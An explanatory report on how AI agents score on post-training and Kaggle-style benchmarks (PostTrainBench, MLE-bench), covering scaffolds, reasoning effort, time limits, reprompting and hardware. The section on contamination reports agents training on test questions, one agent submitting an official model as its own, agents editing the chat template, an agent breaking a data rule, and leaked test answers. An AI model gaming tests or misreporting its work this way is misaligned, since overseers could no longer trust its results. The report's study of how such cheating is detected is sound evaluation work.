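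PostTrainBench's website says the official scores are not directly comparable with the agents' scores because official training usually exceeds the agents' limit of ten hours and one GPU. The official score is still a useful target because it shows that the same base model can reach that level, but it does not show how much of the gap a person could close in ten hours.

A fairer test of general post-training would require the agent to produce one model, scored by its average across all seven tests. A direct comparison between agents and people would require giving engineers the same base model, machine and ten hours, which would be expensive for all 28 pairings.

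### Contamination and other rule-breaking

When Rank and colleagues extended the benchmark to more agents, the judge raised 23 contamination flags across five agents. Opus 4.6 received 12 flags in 84 runs, or one for every seven runs. Eight of the 12 were on HumanEval. GPT-5.3 Codex had one substantive flag, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had none.

In the plainest cases, agents loaded the test questions and trained on them. Others copied test questions into their own training data, or wrote new examples aimed at the exact questions a model had got wrong. One Opus 4.6 run used a public collection of programming exercises that contained problems derived from HumanEval. An agent could use such a collection without knowing it contained those problems, but the effect on the score is the same.

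GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained on function-calling test data for three of the four base models. This may have been partly a mistake, because Hugging Face hosts the test questions under the label "train". The agent's 89% result with Gemma-3-4B was on the same test. The judge would have reset a run it considered contaminated, so the 89% presumably comes from a run that passed. It still deserves more caution than a result from an agent with no runs flagged for contamination.

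Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, broke a different rule. After several failed attempts to train Qwen3-1.7B, it submitted the official instruct version instead. Without the judge, the agent would have appeared to match the human team exactly.

Detected cheating lowers an agent's score because the flagged run is reset to the base score. Opus 4.6 averaged 24.7% over 12 runs on HumanEval, where it was flagged eight times. If each flag was for a different run, and the eight reset runs received about 12.8%, the average base score, the other four must have averaged about 48%.

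If all 12 runs had averaged 48%, the agent's overall score would have been nearly 26 instead of 23.2. This is a rough estimate. Opus 4.6 had no flags on SmolLM3-3B, so at least three of the four remaining runs used that model, and the other base models might have responded differently to legitimate training. Still, the published score could understate what Opus 4.6 can do when it follows the rules.

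Undetected cheating has the opposite effect. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can miss violations or flag innocent runs. The judge reads code, so it can easily notice a script that loads the test questions, but it is less likely to notice that a large public dataset happens to include some of them. The counts alone don't show which kind of error is larger.

Rank and colleagues see a connection between ability and rule-breaking, since the highest-scoring agent also had the most flags. More capable agents may be better at finding shortcuts. High scores do not require rule-breaking, though, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with a score of 21.6 and had no flags. With so few agents, differences in how the companies trained their models could explain the pattern just as well.

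No judge examined the training data of the official models. Their developers had good reason to avoid training on well-known tests, but test questions are widespread online and can end up in very large datasets by accident. If that happened, the official score of 51.1 is somewhat too high as a measure of ability, and the agents closed a larger share of the gap than it appears.

### Scores later in 2026

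Scores had risen quickly up to March. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9. Opus 4.5, released that November, scored 17.1, and Opus 4.6 brought the best score to 23.2 in February 2026. According to PostTrainBench's changelog, Opus 4.7 took first place on 24 April.

The ICML 2026 version of the paper by Rank and colleagues reports a score of 27.9 for the best agent, with the official models still at 51.1. If the base scores also stayed the same, the best agent would have closed 47% of the gap measured from the zero-shot score and 30% measured from the few-shot score. The share of the gap closed would have grown by about a third since March on the zero-shot measure and roughly doubled on the few-shot measure.

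Even 27.9 is within the range the team expected agents to reach mainly by fixing instructions and formats, so the higher score alone does not show that agents had started using better training methods.

Rank and colleagues plan to release harder versions of the benchmark, replacing tests that have become too easy with new ones. The official models may score differently on the new tests, so each version will need its own official score before anyone can calculate a share of the gap.

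A chart that combined scores from different versions of PostTrainBench could make agents appear to get worse when only the benchmark had changed. Scores from the first version may also depend on when someone copied them, because in March the team reran the affected runs of five agents after finding that agents had edited the chat template.

### Newer teachers and visible tests

As agents approach the official scores, it becomes harder to tell whether they are better at research or have better materials. One way to improve a small model is distillation, or training it on the outputs of a stronger model. The official versions of these four models date from 2025, so an agent working in late 2026 can download datasets and open models that the original developers did not have.

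The agent can also act as the teacher. When Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B for medical conversations, it wrote some of the training questions and answers itself. A later agent that knows more medicine would write better answers and might score higher, even if it made the same decisions about how to run the training.

This objection does little to weaken the March result. Agents mostly used existing public datasets, and they finished so far behind the official models that any advantage from newer teachers clearly did not close the gap. The objection matters much more for scores near the official level. If an agent matched the official models in late 2026, part of the credit might belong to whoever built the teacher.

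Distillation is still a legitimate part of post-training. Developers commonly use their large models to train smaller ones, and an engineer starting today would use the best teacher model available. An agent that finds a good teacher and uses it well has done something valuable. But that doesn't show it matched the skill of the original teams, who might also do better now with newer materials.

Giving every agent the same data and teacher models would be one way to separate skill from materials. Rank and colleagues plan to replace the base models with newer ones as they appear. The official versions of the newer models would have been made with more recent resources, so the human reference would keep up to some extent.

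The other objection is overfitting, where a model gets better at particular questions than at similar ones. The agents know which test their model will take and can measure its score during the run, so they can keep whichever version happens to score best, even without training on the test questions.

Suppose an agent trains five versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 40% on a certain kind of question. On a test of 100 such questions, their scores would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about five points. If the scores varied independently, the highest of the five would average nearly 46%. In practice this boost would usually be smaller, because versions of the same model tend to fail on the same hard questions.

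Choosing among versions can therefore add a few points to a score, but it can't raise the function-calling score from 1.5% to 75.9%. A more serious possibility is that the agent trains the model on the narrow style of one test. The function-calling test uses only one part of a larger benchmark, and a model could master the kind of call in that part but fail at longer or less familiar ones. That would weaken the claim that an agent did better than Google at teaching Gemma to use tools.

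The same objection makes the low scores more telling. Agents could look at the test, measure their progress on it and spend the whole run on it, yet the best of them still answered only about six of 120 competition mathematics questions correctly. Testing the models on function-calling questions that the agents had never seen would help explain the high scores. If the Gemma model still beat Google's version on those, the agent would have taught it a more general skill.

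## PostTrainBench: the effect of scaffold, effort, context and time

GPT-5.1 Codex Max closed 28% of the gap to the official models in one scaffold and less than 1% in another, even though Rank and colleagues gave it the same base models, tests, GPU and ten hours in both. Other choices about how to run an agent also changed PostTrainBench scores, but rarely by as much.

One point of the overall score equals about 2.3 percentage points of the gap when the gap is measured from the zero-shot score of 7.5, and about three when it is measured from the few-shot score of 18.1. With the few-shot baseline, an agent closes none of the gap until it scores above 18.1.

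### The same model in different scaffolds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each offer a scaffold for their own models: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. OpenCode is an open-source scaffold that works with models from many companies. Rank and colleagues ran three models in both their maker's scaffold and OpenCode:

| Model | Score in maker's scaffold | Score in OpenCode | Share closed, maker's scaffold | Share closed, OpenCode |
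|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 19.7 | 7.7 | 28% | under 1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 | 14.9 | 24% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1 | 17.3 | 22% | 22% |

PostTrainBench suggests that Codex CLI and Gemini CLI help their models substantially, whereas Claude's results may owe more to the model than to Claude Code. The data support only the claim about Codex CLI. Each score in a model maker's own scaffold is an average over three full sets of runs, but each OpenCode score comes from a single set, which could have been lucky or unlucky.

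The three models' scores in their makers' scaffolds had standard deviations of 2.5, 2.4 and 4.5 points. If OpenCode scores vary as much, the differences in the table have standard errors of about 2.9, 2.8 and 5.2 points. The 12-point difference for Codex Max is four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Gemini's 3.2-point difference could easily be due to chance. Opus 4.5's scores varied so much between runs that this comparison could miss a difference of several points in favor of either scaffold.

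The results on individual tests support the same conclusion. Function calling accounts for 2.3 points of Gemini's 3.2-point difference between scaffolds, and Gemini did better in OpenCode on three other tests. Opus 4.5 had the same average in Claude Code and OpenCode, but its scores on individual tests differed widely. On function calling, it scored 61.7 in Claude Code and 43.0 in OpenCode. On grade-school mathematics, it scored 28.5 in Claude Code and 54.4 in OpenCode.

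Codex Max did badly in OpenCode partly because it sometimes submitted no model at all. *ANDES* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reproduces its scores and marks the averages that include such runs. Four of the seven tests are marked, and they account for about 7 of the 12 points Codex Max lost. Most of the rest came from the tests on Python functions and medical conversations, where the models it submitted scored lower than untrained ones. Either failure can happen even when an agent knows a lot about post-training.

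Small details of a scaffold can affect whether a run produces anything. Claude Code can run jobs in the background, and an agent may wrongly assume that a job will finish after the session ends. Rank and colleagues therefore instructed Claude Code to make sure that every process finishes before its last message.

But a good scaffold does not make up for a weak model. Qwen3 Max, a model from Alibaba, scored 7.4 in Claude Code, about the same as no training. Many of its runs ended within three hours without producing a usable model.

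### Reasoning effort and the context window

More reasoning lowered one model's score and raised another's:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Score | Share of the gap closed | Average time | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Low | 15.5 | 18% | 3 h 45 min | 1.1 million |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Medium | 19.7 | 28% | 4 h 3 min | 1.0 million |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | High | 17.2 | 22% | 5 h 29 min | 1.9 million |
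| GPT-5.3 Codex | Medium | 13.8 | 14% | 53 min | 10.6 million |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | High | 17.8 | 23% | 1 h 39 min | 29.1 million |

Codex Max's context window holds 400,000 tokens, the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes. Beyond that, the scaffold has to compress the record into a summary, a step called compaction. The summary may omit which training setting failed an hour ago, or why the agent rejected a dataset. High effort nearly doubled Codex Max's token use, so its runs needed compaction more often. Rank and colleagues believe this is why it scored lower at high effort than at medium.

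In one of their runs, an agent may have lost information this way. Codex Max was training Qwen3-4B for creative writing under a rule against using OpenAI's models to write training data. About two and a half hours in, it noted the rule and switched to public datasets. Around the seventh hour, after several failed attempts at training, it used an OpenAI model to write data anyway, without mentioning the rule again. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of its context. An agent that lost a note about a failed experiment in the same way could score lower.

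Compaction can't explain all the results in the table. Low effort used only slightly more tokens than medium but scored four points lower, and GPT-5.3 Codex improved even though it nearly tripled its token use. GPT-5.3 Codex also spent almost twice as long on each run at high effort, so some of its gain may have come from doing more work rather than from reasoning more at each step.

Both differences between medium and high effort are also about as large as the variation between runs. Moving from medium to high effort lowered Codex Max's score by 2.5 points and raised GPT-5.3 Codex's by 4.0. The standard deviations were 2.5 for Codex Max at medium effort and 3.6 for GPT-5.3 Codex at high effort. A few more sets of runs might shrink or reverse either difference.

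If compaction does hurt, a larger context window should help. In March 2026, Rank and colleagues added a version of Opus 4.6 with a window of one million tokens. It scored 24.8, according to Zhao and colleagues' table, compared with 23.2 for the original version. The share of the gap closed rose from 36% to 40%. The 1.7-point increase is in the expected direction but smaller than the original version's standard deviation of 1.8.

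The larger context window raised scores most on Python functions, from 24.7 to 37.3, and grade-school mathematics, from 41.0 to 51.3. Scores fell on medical conversations, competition mathematics and creative writing. Contamination flags had lowered the original version's score on Python functions, so part of that increase could reflect fewer flagged runs. The larger window might itself have reduced the number of flagged runs by keeping the rules in context for longer.

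### Time limits and agents that stop early

Rank and colleagues also varied the time limit. With one hour, agents scored about 10 to 12, which is 6% to 10% of the gap. Opus 4.5 improved as the limit rose to about five hours, then levelled off near the 17.1 it scored with ten hours. Codex Max kept improving up to the ten-hour limit.

The prompt states the time limit, so a longer limit may change an agent's plan from the start. Codex Max used only about four hours on average when it had ten, so some of its improvement may have come from choosing larger training jobs rather than from work in the final hours. Opus 4.5 checked the remaining time regularly but could still waste much of it, which reduces the benefit of extra hours. For example, the Gemma run from the previous section spent nearly six hours on a training job that never finished.

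Most agents stopped well before the ten-hour limit. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped within two or three hours. A run ends when the model sends a final message instead of calling a tool. In ordinary use, the user can then ask for more, but PostTrainBench has no user. The prompt gives ten hours as a maximum and does not tell the agent to use them all. Coding agents may also have learned from tasks that end once the code works, which would encourage them to stop at the first model that loads and scores reasonably well.

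Within each scaffold, agents that worked longer tended to score higher. Better models may also work longer, so the extra hours may not have caused the higher scores. Codex Max worked longer at high effort than at medium effort but scored lower.

Rank and colleagues tried raising the time limit to 20 hours, but they discontinued these runs because agents often stopped well short of even ten hours. Runs that end so early don't show what an agent could do with 20 hours.

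Telling an agent to continue had a much larger effect. *One Sentence Pushed GPT-5.4 to the Top of the AI Leaderboard* (2026), an article by the web agency WebEdge, reports that Hardik Bhatnagar, one of PostTrainBench's creators, found that GPT-5.4 was using only about an hour and a half of its ten hours. With the message "You still have time, keep improving", its score rose from 20.2 to 28.2.

That raised its share of the gap from 29% to 47%, or from 6% to 31% if the gap is measured from the few-shot score. The eight-point increase in score is more than three times the standard deviation of GPT-5.4's ordinary score, so it is unlikely to be luck.

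Rank and colleagues call a run "reprompted" if a person told the agent to continue each time it stopped early. On 29 April they added GPT-5.5 to the leaderboard in both ordinary and reprompted versions.

Reprompting can change which company's model appears to be ahead. Opus 4.7 scored 28.6 in Zhao and colleagues' table. Its lead over GPT-5.4 shrinks from more than eight points without reprompting to about a third of a point with it.

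The message to GPT-5.4 contained no advice about post-training. The agent could have learned how much time was left by running the timer itself, and a few lines of code in the scaffold could send the same message automatically. GPT-5.4's ordinary score evidently understated how well it could do post-training, because the agent stopped too soon.

### AutoTrainess: written rules for the agent

Some researchers have built scaffolds specifically for post-training. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, observed that even strong agents made basic mistakes with only a command line, such as formatting the training data with the wrong chat template. They wrote down how experienced engineers avoid such mistakes and turned it into instructions and scripts, which the agent follows in a cycle:

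1. The agent reads the log of earlier experiments, identifies the main problem, and sets a goal and a test of success for the next experiment.
2. It prepares training data. Before choosing a format, it has to inspect how the test presents questions and reads answers. It then removes duplicates, corrupted examples and possible test questions. If the data fail these checks, it either repairs them or looks for a different source.
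3. It trains the model with LlamaFactory, an existing toolkit, and may not switch to another one when something breaks. It has to complete a small trial run before a large one, and it may use reinforcement learning only if recent results support doing so.
4. It evaluates the model, reads 15 randomly chosen answers, and decides whether the failures come mainly from the data, the training or the answer format.
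5. It records the settings, the result and the next step in the log, so the information survives even if the scaffold compresses the conversation.

The agents had ten hours on an H20, an Nvidia GPU with much less computing power than the H100, so their scores are not strictly comparable with those on the PostTrainBench leaderboard. The comparison with and without AutoTrainess used the same GPU:

| Agent | Score without AutoTrainess | Score with AutoTrainess | Share of the gap closed |
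|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenCode | 12.1 | 19.6 | 11% → 28% |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 19.7 | 23.4 | 28% → 36% |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI | 23.2 | 26.9 | 36% → 45% |

GPT-5.4 gained 3.7 points from AutoTrainess, about as much as it gained from moving from OpenCode to Codex CLI. The AutoTrainess gain is somewhat uncertain, because GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI without AutoTrainess scored 23.2 in this comparison but 20.2 on the PostTrainBench leaderboard. Differences in hardware, settings or luck can evidently move the score by almost as much as AutoTrainess did. The 7.5-point gain for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is more convincing, although nearly half of it came from one of the four base models, Gemma-3-4B.

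Yu and colleagues also removed one part of AutoTrainess at a time, using only Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.4 scored 26.7 without AutoTrainess and 32.6 with all of it. Removing the data instructions lowered the score to 29.1. Removing the training instructions lowered it to 20.2, and removing the evaluation or logging instructions also brought it below 26.7. The parts seem to depend on each other, since an agent told where to find a trained model may fail if nothing tells it to save the model there.

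Much of the benefit of AutoTrainess seems to come from keeping the agent working. On Qwen3-4B, GPT-5.4 moved from training to evaluation 86 times without AutoTrainess and kept five improvements. With AutoTrainess, it did so 111 times and kept seven. About one experiment in sixteen led to a lasting improvement either way, so the agent ran more experiments with AutoTrainess but was hardly better at choosing them. Reprompting also makes an agent do more work, and GPT-5.4 scored higher with reprompting on an H100 (28.2) than with AutoTrainess on the slower H20 (26.9).

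### ANDES: a tool that writes the training data

Getting good training examples is one of the hardest parts of the work, and ANDES is a tool that does it for the agent. Zhao and colleagues argue that searching the web for data and cleaning it overwhelms the limited context of many agents. With ANDES, the agent instead requests new data by describing a skill, such as multi-step arithmetic, and specifying the number and format of the examples.

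The tool starts from a tree of more than 1,000 scenarios, grouped by topic and theme. One branch goes from cybersecurity to preventing information leaks to specific preventive measures. A language model selects the scenarios that suit the requested skill, and for each one a model writes a question that exercises the skill in that setting, then an answer. Other scenarios supply general examples. As the tool finds topics that suit the skill, it uses them more often, and it adds new scenarios when a topic has few left.

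A model then criticises each answer, discards those that need too much repair, and rewrites the rest. Another check flags questions that differ in setting but require the same reasoning. The agent receives the data with a report on any such repetition, and can request different data next time.

The agent ran on GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 7.5 in OpenCode and 33.4 with ANDES, which raised the share of the gap it closed from zero to 59%, or to 46% if the gap is measured from the few-shot score. With ANDES, it outscored Opus 4.7 by almost five points, and its average on function calling, 85.7, was slightly above that of the official models.

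This comparison overstates the effect of the data tool. In OpenCode, GLM-4.7's average was the same as the untrained models' on five of the seven tests, which suggests that it rarely submitted a usable model. A scaffold that prevented this would have raised its score even without the data tool.

Wizwand's *General Reasoning Average on PostTrainBench*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists GLM-4.7 at about 20 with the scaffold alone and 31.9 with ANDES, a data tool. The page's score for the official model, 44.8, matches that of SmolLM3-3B, whose base version scores 4.5. The scaffold alone therefore closed about 38% of the gap between the base and official models, and adding ANDES raised this to 68%. More than half of the improvement on this base model may have been unrelated to the new data.

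ANDES also gave GLM-4.7 help that agents in the standard benchmark lacked, by using language models to write, criticise and rewrite its training data. The standard agents could write examples themselves or use open models, but the rules barred them from using OpenAI's models to produce training data for tests graded by an OpenAI model. Opus 4.7 might also have scored higher with a tool like ANDES.

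### Whose expertise a scaffold contains

Yu and colleagues describe AutoTrainess as human experience placed outside the model. Whether the higher scores count as the agent's own ability depends partly on which decisions are built into the scaffold.

For example, an agent can adjust all of a model's weights or use LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added weights. Rank and colleagues left this choice to the agent, and GPT-5.3 Codex used LoRA on almost every task. AutoTrainess requires the agent to adjust all the weights during supervised fine-tuning. If that rule improves the result, some of the credit belongs to the people who wrote it, because they made a research decision that the original benchmark left to the agent.

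The opposite view is that AutoTrainess is ordinary equipment that GPT-5.4 lacked. Human researchers also work with toolkits, checklists and advice from colleagues, and the teams behind the official models did not write all their software from scratch. Testing an agent without such tools would underestimate what a company could achieve with it, and a company deciding how much post-training to hand over cares about what the agent and tools achieve together.

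Both views are reasonable. The score with AutoTrainess or ANDES is the better guide to what someone can get out of the model today, but a worse guide to whether the model could work out how to do an unfamiliar kind of research for which nobody has written the rules yet. Reprompting raises this problem much less, because the reprompting message contains no knowledge about post-training.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained twice as many points from AutoTrainess as GPT-5.4 did. This may be because GPT-5.4 already knew more of what the rules contain, though a weaker agent also has more room to improve. Yu and colleagues also tried smaller models as agents and found that they performed poorly, so the rules were not enough by themselves.

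Giving engineers ANDES, ten hours and one GPU would be a more direct test. If they also gained 25 points from ANDES, the tool would not have narrowed the gap between agents and people. If they gained little because they already knew how to make good data, ANDES would have supplied something that the agent lacked and people had.

Later systems rely less on rules that people wrote. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes Meta-Train, in which the agent proposes and tries training strategies, and decides what to change based largely on its own earlier code, logs and scores. People still designed this process.

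The agent's model can also learn from such experiments directly. *RSI-Prime* (2026) describes an earlier system, RSI-Dojo, that collects and filters records of agents doing post-training, then fine-tunes the agent's model on them. RSI-Prime develops the same approach for longer experiments. An agent trained this way would have the expertise in its weights and could use it in a plain scaffold. Its score would then reflect the model's own ability, but a high score on tasks like those in its training might not mean that it would do well at other kinds of research.

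## MLE-bench: the effect of attempts and hardware

MLE-bench consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model from a given dataset. When OpenAI released the benchmark in October 2024, the best agent tested earned a medal within 24 hours in about 17% of the competitions. By November 2026, the best agents did so in about 71%. Better models and better scaffolds both contributed. Many of the later agents also had more powerful GPUs, although hardware made little difference in the original experiments.

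### How the benchmark works

For *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) screened 586 competitions by hand and chose 75. The tasks include predicting taxi fares, recognising plant diseases in photographs and detecting whale calls in recordings. They judged that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to 22 of the 75 in under two hours, excluding model training time. Another 38 would take two to ten hours, and the remaining 15 would take longer.

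The agent receives the description and the data. It has to train a model and submit the model's predictions for a test set. Kaggle often keeps the original test answers private, so in those cases the team held back part of the public training data as a new test set. They then work out where the agent's score would have placed it on the competition's final leaderboard and award medals by Kaggle's thresholds:

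| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% |

The main score is the percentage of attempts that earn any medal.

### What a medal says about people

An agent with a bronze medal has beaten at least 60% of the teams in a small competition, or 90% in a large one. But those teams worked under looser limits than the agent. They often had weeks or months, and many competitions let them submit up to five times a day and see a score each time. They could also read code that other competitors had published. The agent can check only that its submission is in a valid format.

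The agent also has advantages over the human entrants. One of the whale competitions dates from 2013, so its entrants lacked the methods and pre-trained models that an agent can use now. The leaderboards presumably also include people who spent only a few hours on the problem.

Medal counts on MLE-bench are not directly comparable to those on Kaggle. o1-preview averaged seven gold medals, and Kaggle requires five for its Grandmaster title, but the model used newer technology, worked on slightly altered datasets, and won some of its medals in competitions where Kaggle awarded none. A perfect score would still be rare for a person, since it requires medals in all 75 competitions and Chan and colleagues found only nine people who had ever won medals in that many.

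Medals also show little about how close the scores were. In a competition to identify cacti in aerial photographs, 150 teams share a perfect score of 1.0. According to *MLE-World* (2026), a submission scoring 0.99996 there wins no medal. Some researchers therefore prefer the average percentile, which is roughly the share of human entries that the agent beats. The two measures can rank agents differently. In *AIRA2* (2026), Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues compared agents on 30 of the competitions. CobraAgent won medals in 79% of runs and Meta's AIRA2 agent in 72%, but AIRA2 had the higher average percentile, 81.5 to CobraAgent's 72.7.

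### More attempts and more time

Chan and colleagues varied one part of the setup at a time, mostly with GPT-4o. The standard setup was AIDE, the tree-search scaffold from RE-Bench, with 24 hours and one A10, a GPU with 24 GB of memory:

| Model | Setup | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Standard | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o | OpenHands scaffold | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | MLAB scaffold | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 100 hours | 11.8% |
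| GPT-4o | Six attempts | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o | No GPU | 9.1% |
| GPT-4o | Two A10s | 10.2% |
| o1-preview | Standard | 16.9% |
| o1-preview | Eight attempts | 34.1% |

Agents using the general-purpose scaffolds OpenHands and MLAB often stopped early, sometimes within minutes. AIDE keeps asking the model for improvements until time runs out or it reaches a cap on the number of solutions. These repeated requests have an effect similar to reprompting on PostTrainBench.

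For repeated attempts, the team estimated the chance that at least one of *k* attempts wins a medal. If *c* of *n* recorded runs on a competition won one, the estimate is:

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no medal. If two of 16 runs won medals, eight runs chosen at random from the 16 would include at least one medal 77% of the time. The team averaged this estimate over all 75 competitions.

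Giving o1-preview eight attempts at each competition instead of one doubled its medal rate, from 16.9% to 34.1%. If the agent had a 16.9% chance of a medal in every competition, eight attempts would have produced at least one medal in 77% of them. The actual rate was lower because the agent won medals often in some competitions and almost never in others, where extra attempts could not help much.

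A user would also have to choose the best attempt by the agent's own validation score, measured on data held out from training. Hambardzumyan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which choosing by the real test score instead raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points, so part of the gain from repeated attempts would disappear in practice.

Repeated attempts seem to help a strong agent much less. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports that its agent won a medal in at least one of three runs on 54 of the 75 competitions (72.0%), compared with an average of 70.2% for a single run. The agent won medals in nearly the same competitions each time.

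More time helped GPT-4o only slightly. It won many of its medals in the first couple of hours, and extending the run from 24 to 100 hours raised its medal rate by about three percentage points. The number of medals sometimes fell during a run because AIDE replaced a winning solution with one it wrongly rated higher.

Later agents have made better use of extra time. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, *MLE-Bench*, an agent called PiEvolve scored 52.0% with 12 hours and 61.3% with 24. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) report in *Pro² Agent* that their agent scored 70.7% with 24 hours and 76.0% with 48. Their difference is only four competitions, and they ran each version once, so some of it could be luck.

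### Why extra GPUs did not help in 2024

GPT-4o did about as well with no GPU as with one. It scored 1.5 points higher with two GPUs than with one, but the standard error of the two-GPU score alone was 2.0 points. Chan and colleagues read several logs from the two-GPU runs and found no attempt to use the second GPU.

A second GPU sits idle unless the agent writes code that splits a training job across both or runs two experiments at once. Even one GPU adds little if the agent only plans experiments that a CPU can handle. The test machine had the equivalent of 36 CPU cores, which is plenty for small models. On the leaderboard, GPT-4o won medals in 19% of the low-complexity competitions but only 3% of the medium ones. The low-complexity ones have much smaller datasets, so a powerful GPU probably helps less with them.

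The agents also rarely considered how long their code would run, and they sometimes crashed the machine by using too much memory. A second GPU will probably not help an agent much if it plans its time badly.

### Later studies of hardware

Hambardzumyan and colleagues built the AIRA2 scaffold to use several GPUs. It keeps a collection of solutions and their scores. Whenever a GPU becomes free, even if others are still running, the scaffold picks an earlier solution, favouring those with high scores, and starts an agent on that GPU to improve it. Sometimes it picks two solutions and asks the agent to combine them.

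They ran this system on 30 of the competitions with Gemini 3.0 Pro and Nvidia H200 GPUs, which have far more memory than an A10. The table shows the medal rates:

| GPUs | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 22% | 41% | 51% |
| Four | 38% | 56% | 62% |
| Eight | 39% | 58% | 61% |
| Eight, with every attempt starting from scratch | 35% | 46% | 47% |

Going from one GPU to four added about 14 points at 24 hours, but going to eight added almost nothing more. The last row shows that how an agent uses the GPUs matters as much as how many it has. When attempts could not build on earlier solutions, eight GPUs started quickly but finished slightly below a single GPU whose attempts could build on them. The standard errors are about five points, so small differences in the table mean little.

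The team also fitted a formula for the average percentile, *P*, after *t* hours on *N* GPUs:

*P* = 100 × *g* ÷ (*g* + 1), where *g* = 0.973 × log(2.631*t* + 1) × log(4.854*N* + 1)

With base-10 logarithms, the formula gives 57 for one GPU over 24 hours and 74 for eight GPUs, close to the measured 56.8 and 71.8. It gives only 77 for sixteen GPUs, which the team did not test.

The benefit of extra computing time also depends on reliable scoring. AIRA2 normally scores every solution against a fixed set of answers hidden from its agents. When the agents scored their own solutions instead, their average percentile stayed at about 56 between 24 and 72 hours, while the normal version's rose from 72 to 76. Bugs or an easy split of the data can mislead agents that score their own solutions, and more experiments give them more chances to keep a bad solution that looks good.

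Other scaffolds aim to use a single GPU's time more efficiently. *MARS* (Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that favours a one-hour training run over a four-hour one if the results are comparable. It won medals in 56.0% of competitions on one A100, an older data-centre GPU than the H100. A version called MARS+ reached 62.7% on two H100s, but both the number and the type of GPU differed between the two results.

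The type of GPU can change an agent's results even when the time limit stays the same. *InferenceBench* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 two hours on either an H100 or an A100 to speed up the software that runs a language model. In one scenario, it made the software 25.8 times as fast as the starting version on the H100, but only 8.4 times as fast on the A100. It passed in 10 of 12 cases on the H100 and 7 on the A100. The agent seems to have relied on an approach that suited the newer H100 better.

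Some recent agents can build systems that need several GPUs. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides four of Nvidia's newer GB300 GPUs for most tasks and sixteen for one. Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat software built by human engineers on all six tasks, using the same hardware, which would be hard to do with most of the GPUs idle. The other ten agents averaged less than half of Claude Opus 5.5's overall score.

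The 2024 finding that extra hardware doesn't help therefore no longer holds for agents in general. GPT-4o gained nothing because neither it nor its scaffold planned work for the extra hardware, and an agent that also failed to do this would still gain nothing today.

### From 17% to over 70%

These results from the public leaderboard and Pro² Agent's comparison table show how quickly the medal rate rose:

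| Date | Agent | Main model | Hours | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 24 | 17.1% |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | 24 | 31.6% |
| November 2025 | Thesis | GPT-5-Codex | 24 | 48.4% |
| December 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 24 | 56.4% |
| February 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 61.3% |
| August 2026 | ScienceFlow | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 | 70.2% |
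| November 2026 | Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 24 | 70.7% |

Scores on MLE-bench Lite, the 22 low-complexity competitions, are often much higher than scores on all 75. R&D-Agent with GPT-5 scored 68% on Lite but 35% on the full set, so a score quoted without saying which set it covers can be badly misleading.

The highest score on the leaderboard, 77.8% for an agent called Disarray in February 2026, carries a warning that the agent used leaked test answers, as does LoongFlow's 62.7%. In one competition, a data field reveals whether a person's request for a free pizza succeeded, which is what the model is supposed to predict. The benchmark's maintainers list four competitions with such leaks, worth 5.3 points together, so they can't account for all of Disarray's lead over MLEvolve. The warning depends on developers reporting the problem, so other agents may have used leaked answers without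 anyone noticing.

### Gains from models and gains from scaffolds

Some pairs of results share either a scaffold or a model:

| What changed | What stayed the same | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1-preview | AIDE | 8.7% → 16.9% |
| o1-preview → o3 with GPT-4.1 | R&D-Agent | 22.4% → 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro → Gemini 3.1 Pro | AIRA2, 30 competitions | 57.8% → 72.2% |
| AIDE → R&D-Agent | o1-preview | 17.1% → 22.4% |
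| ML-Master → InternAgent | DeepSeek-R1 | 29.3% → 36.4% |
| Leeroo → PiEvolve | Mainly Gemini 3 Pro | 50.7% → 61.3% |

A newer model added 8 to 14 points, and a different scaffold added 5 to 11. These ranges don't show that models matter more than scaffolds, because the pairs compared come from different periods and some teams may have used different hardware. *Praxist* (2026) separates its results from the public leaderboard because the leaderboard entries come from runs under different conditions.

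Chen and colleagues' tests of Pro² Agent on MLE-bench Lite isolate the scaffold's effect better, since every version used the same models, tools and time. A simple coding loop won medals with 12% of its first complete solutions. Letting the agent search for relevant methods beforehand raised this to 29%. The full Pro² scaffold reached 58%. It has the agent first list what is likely to limit its score and then look for remedies.

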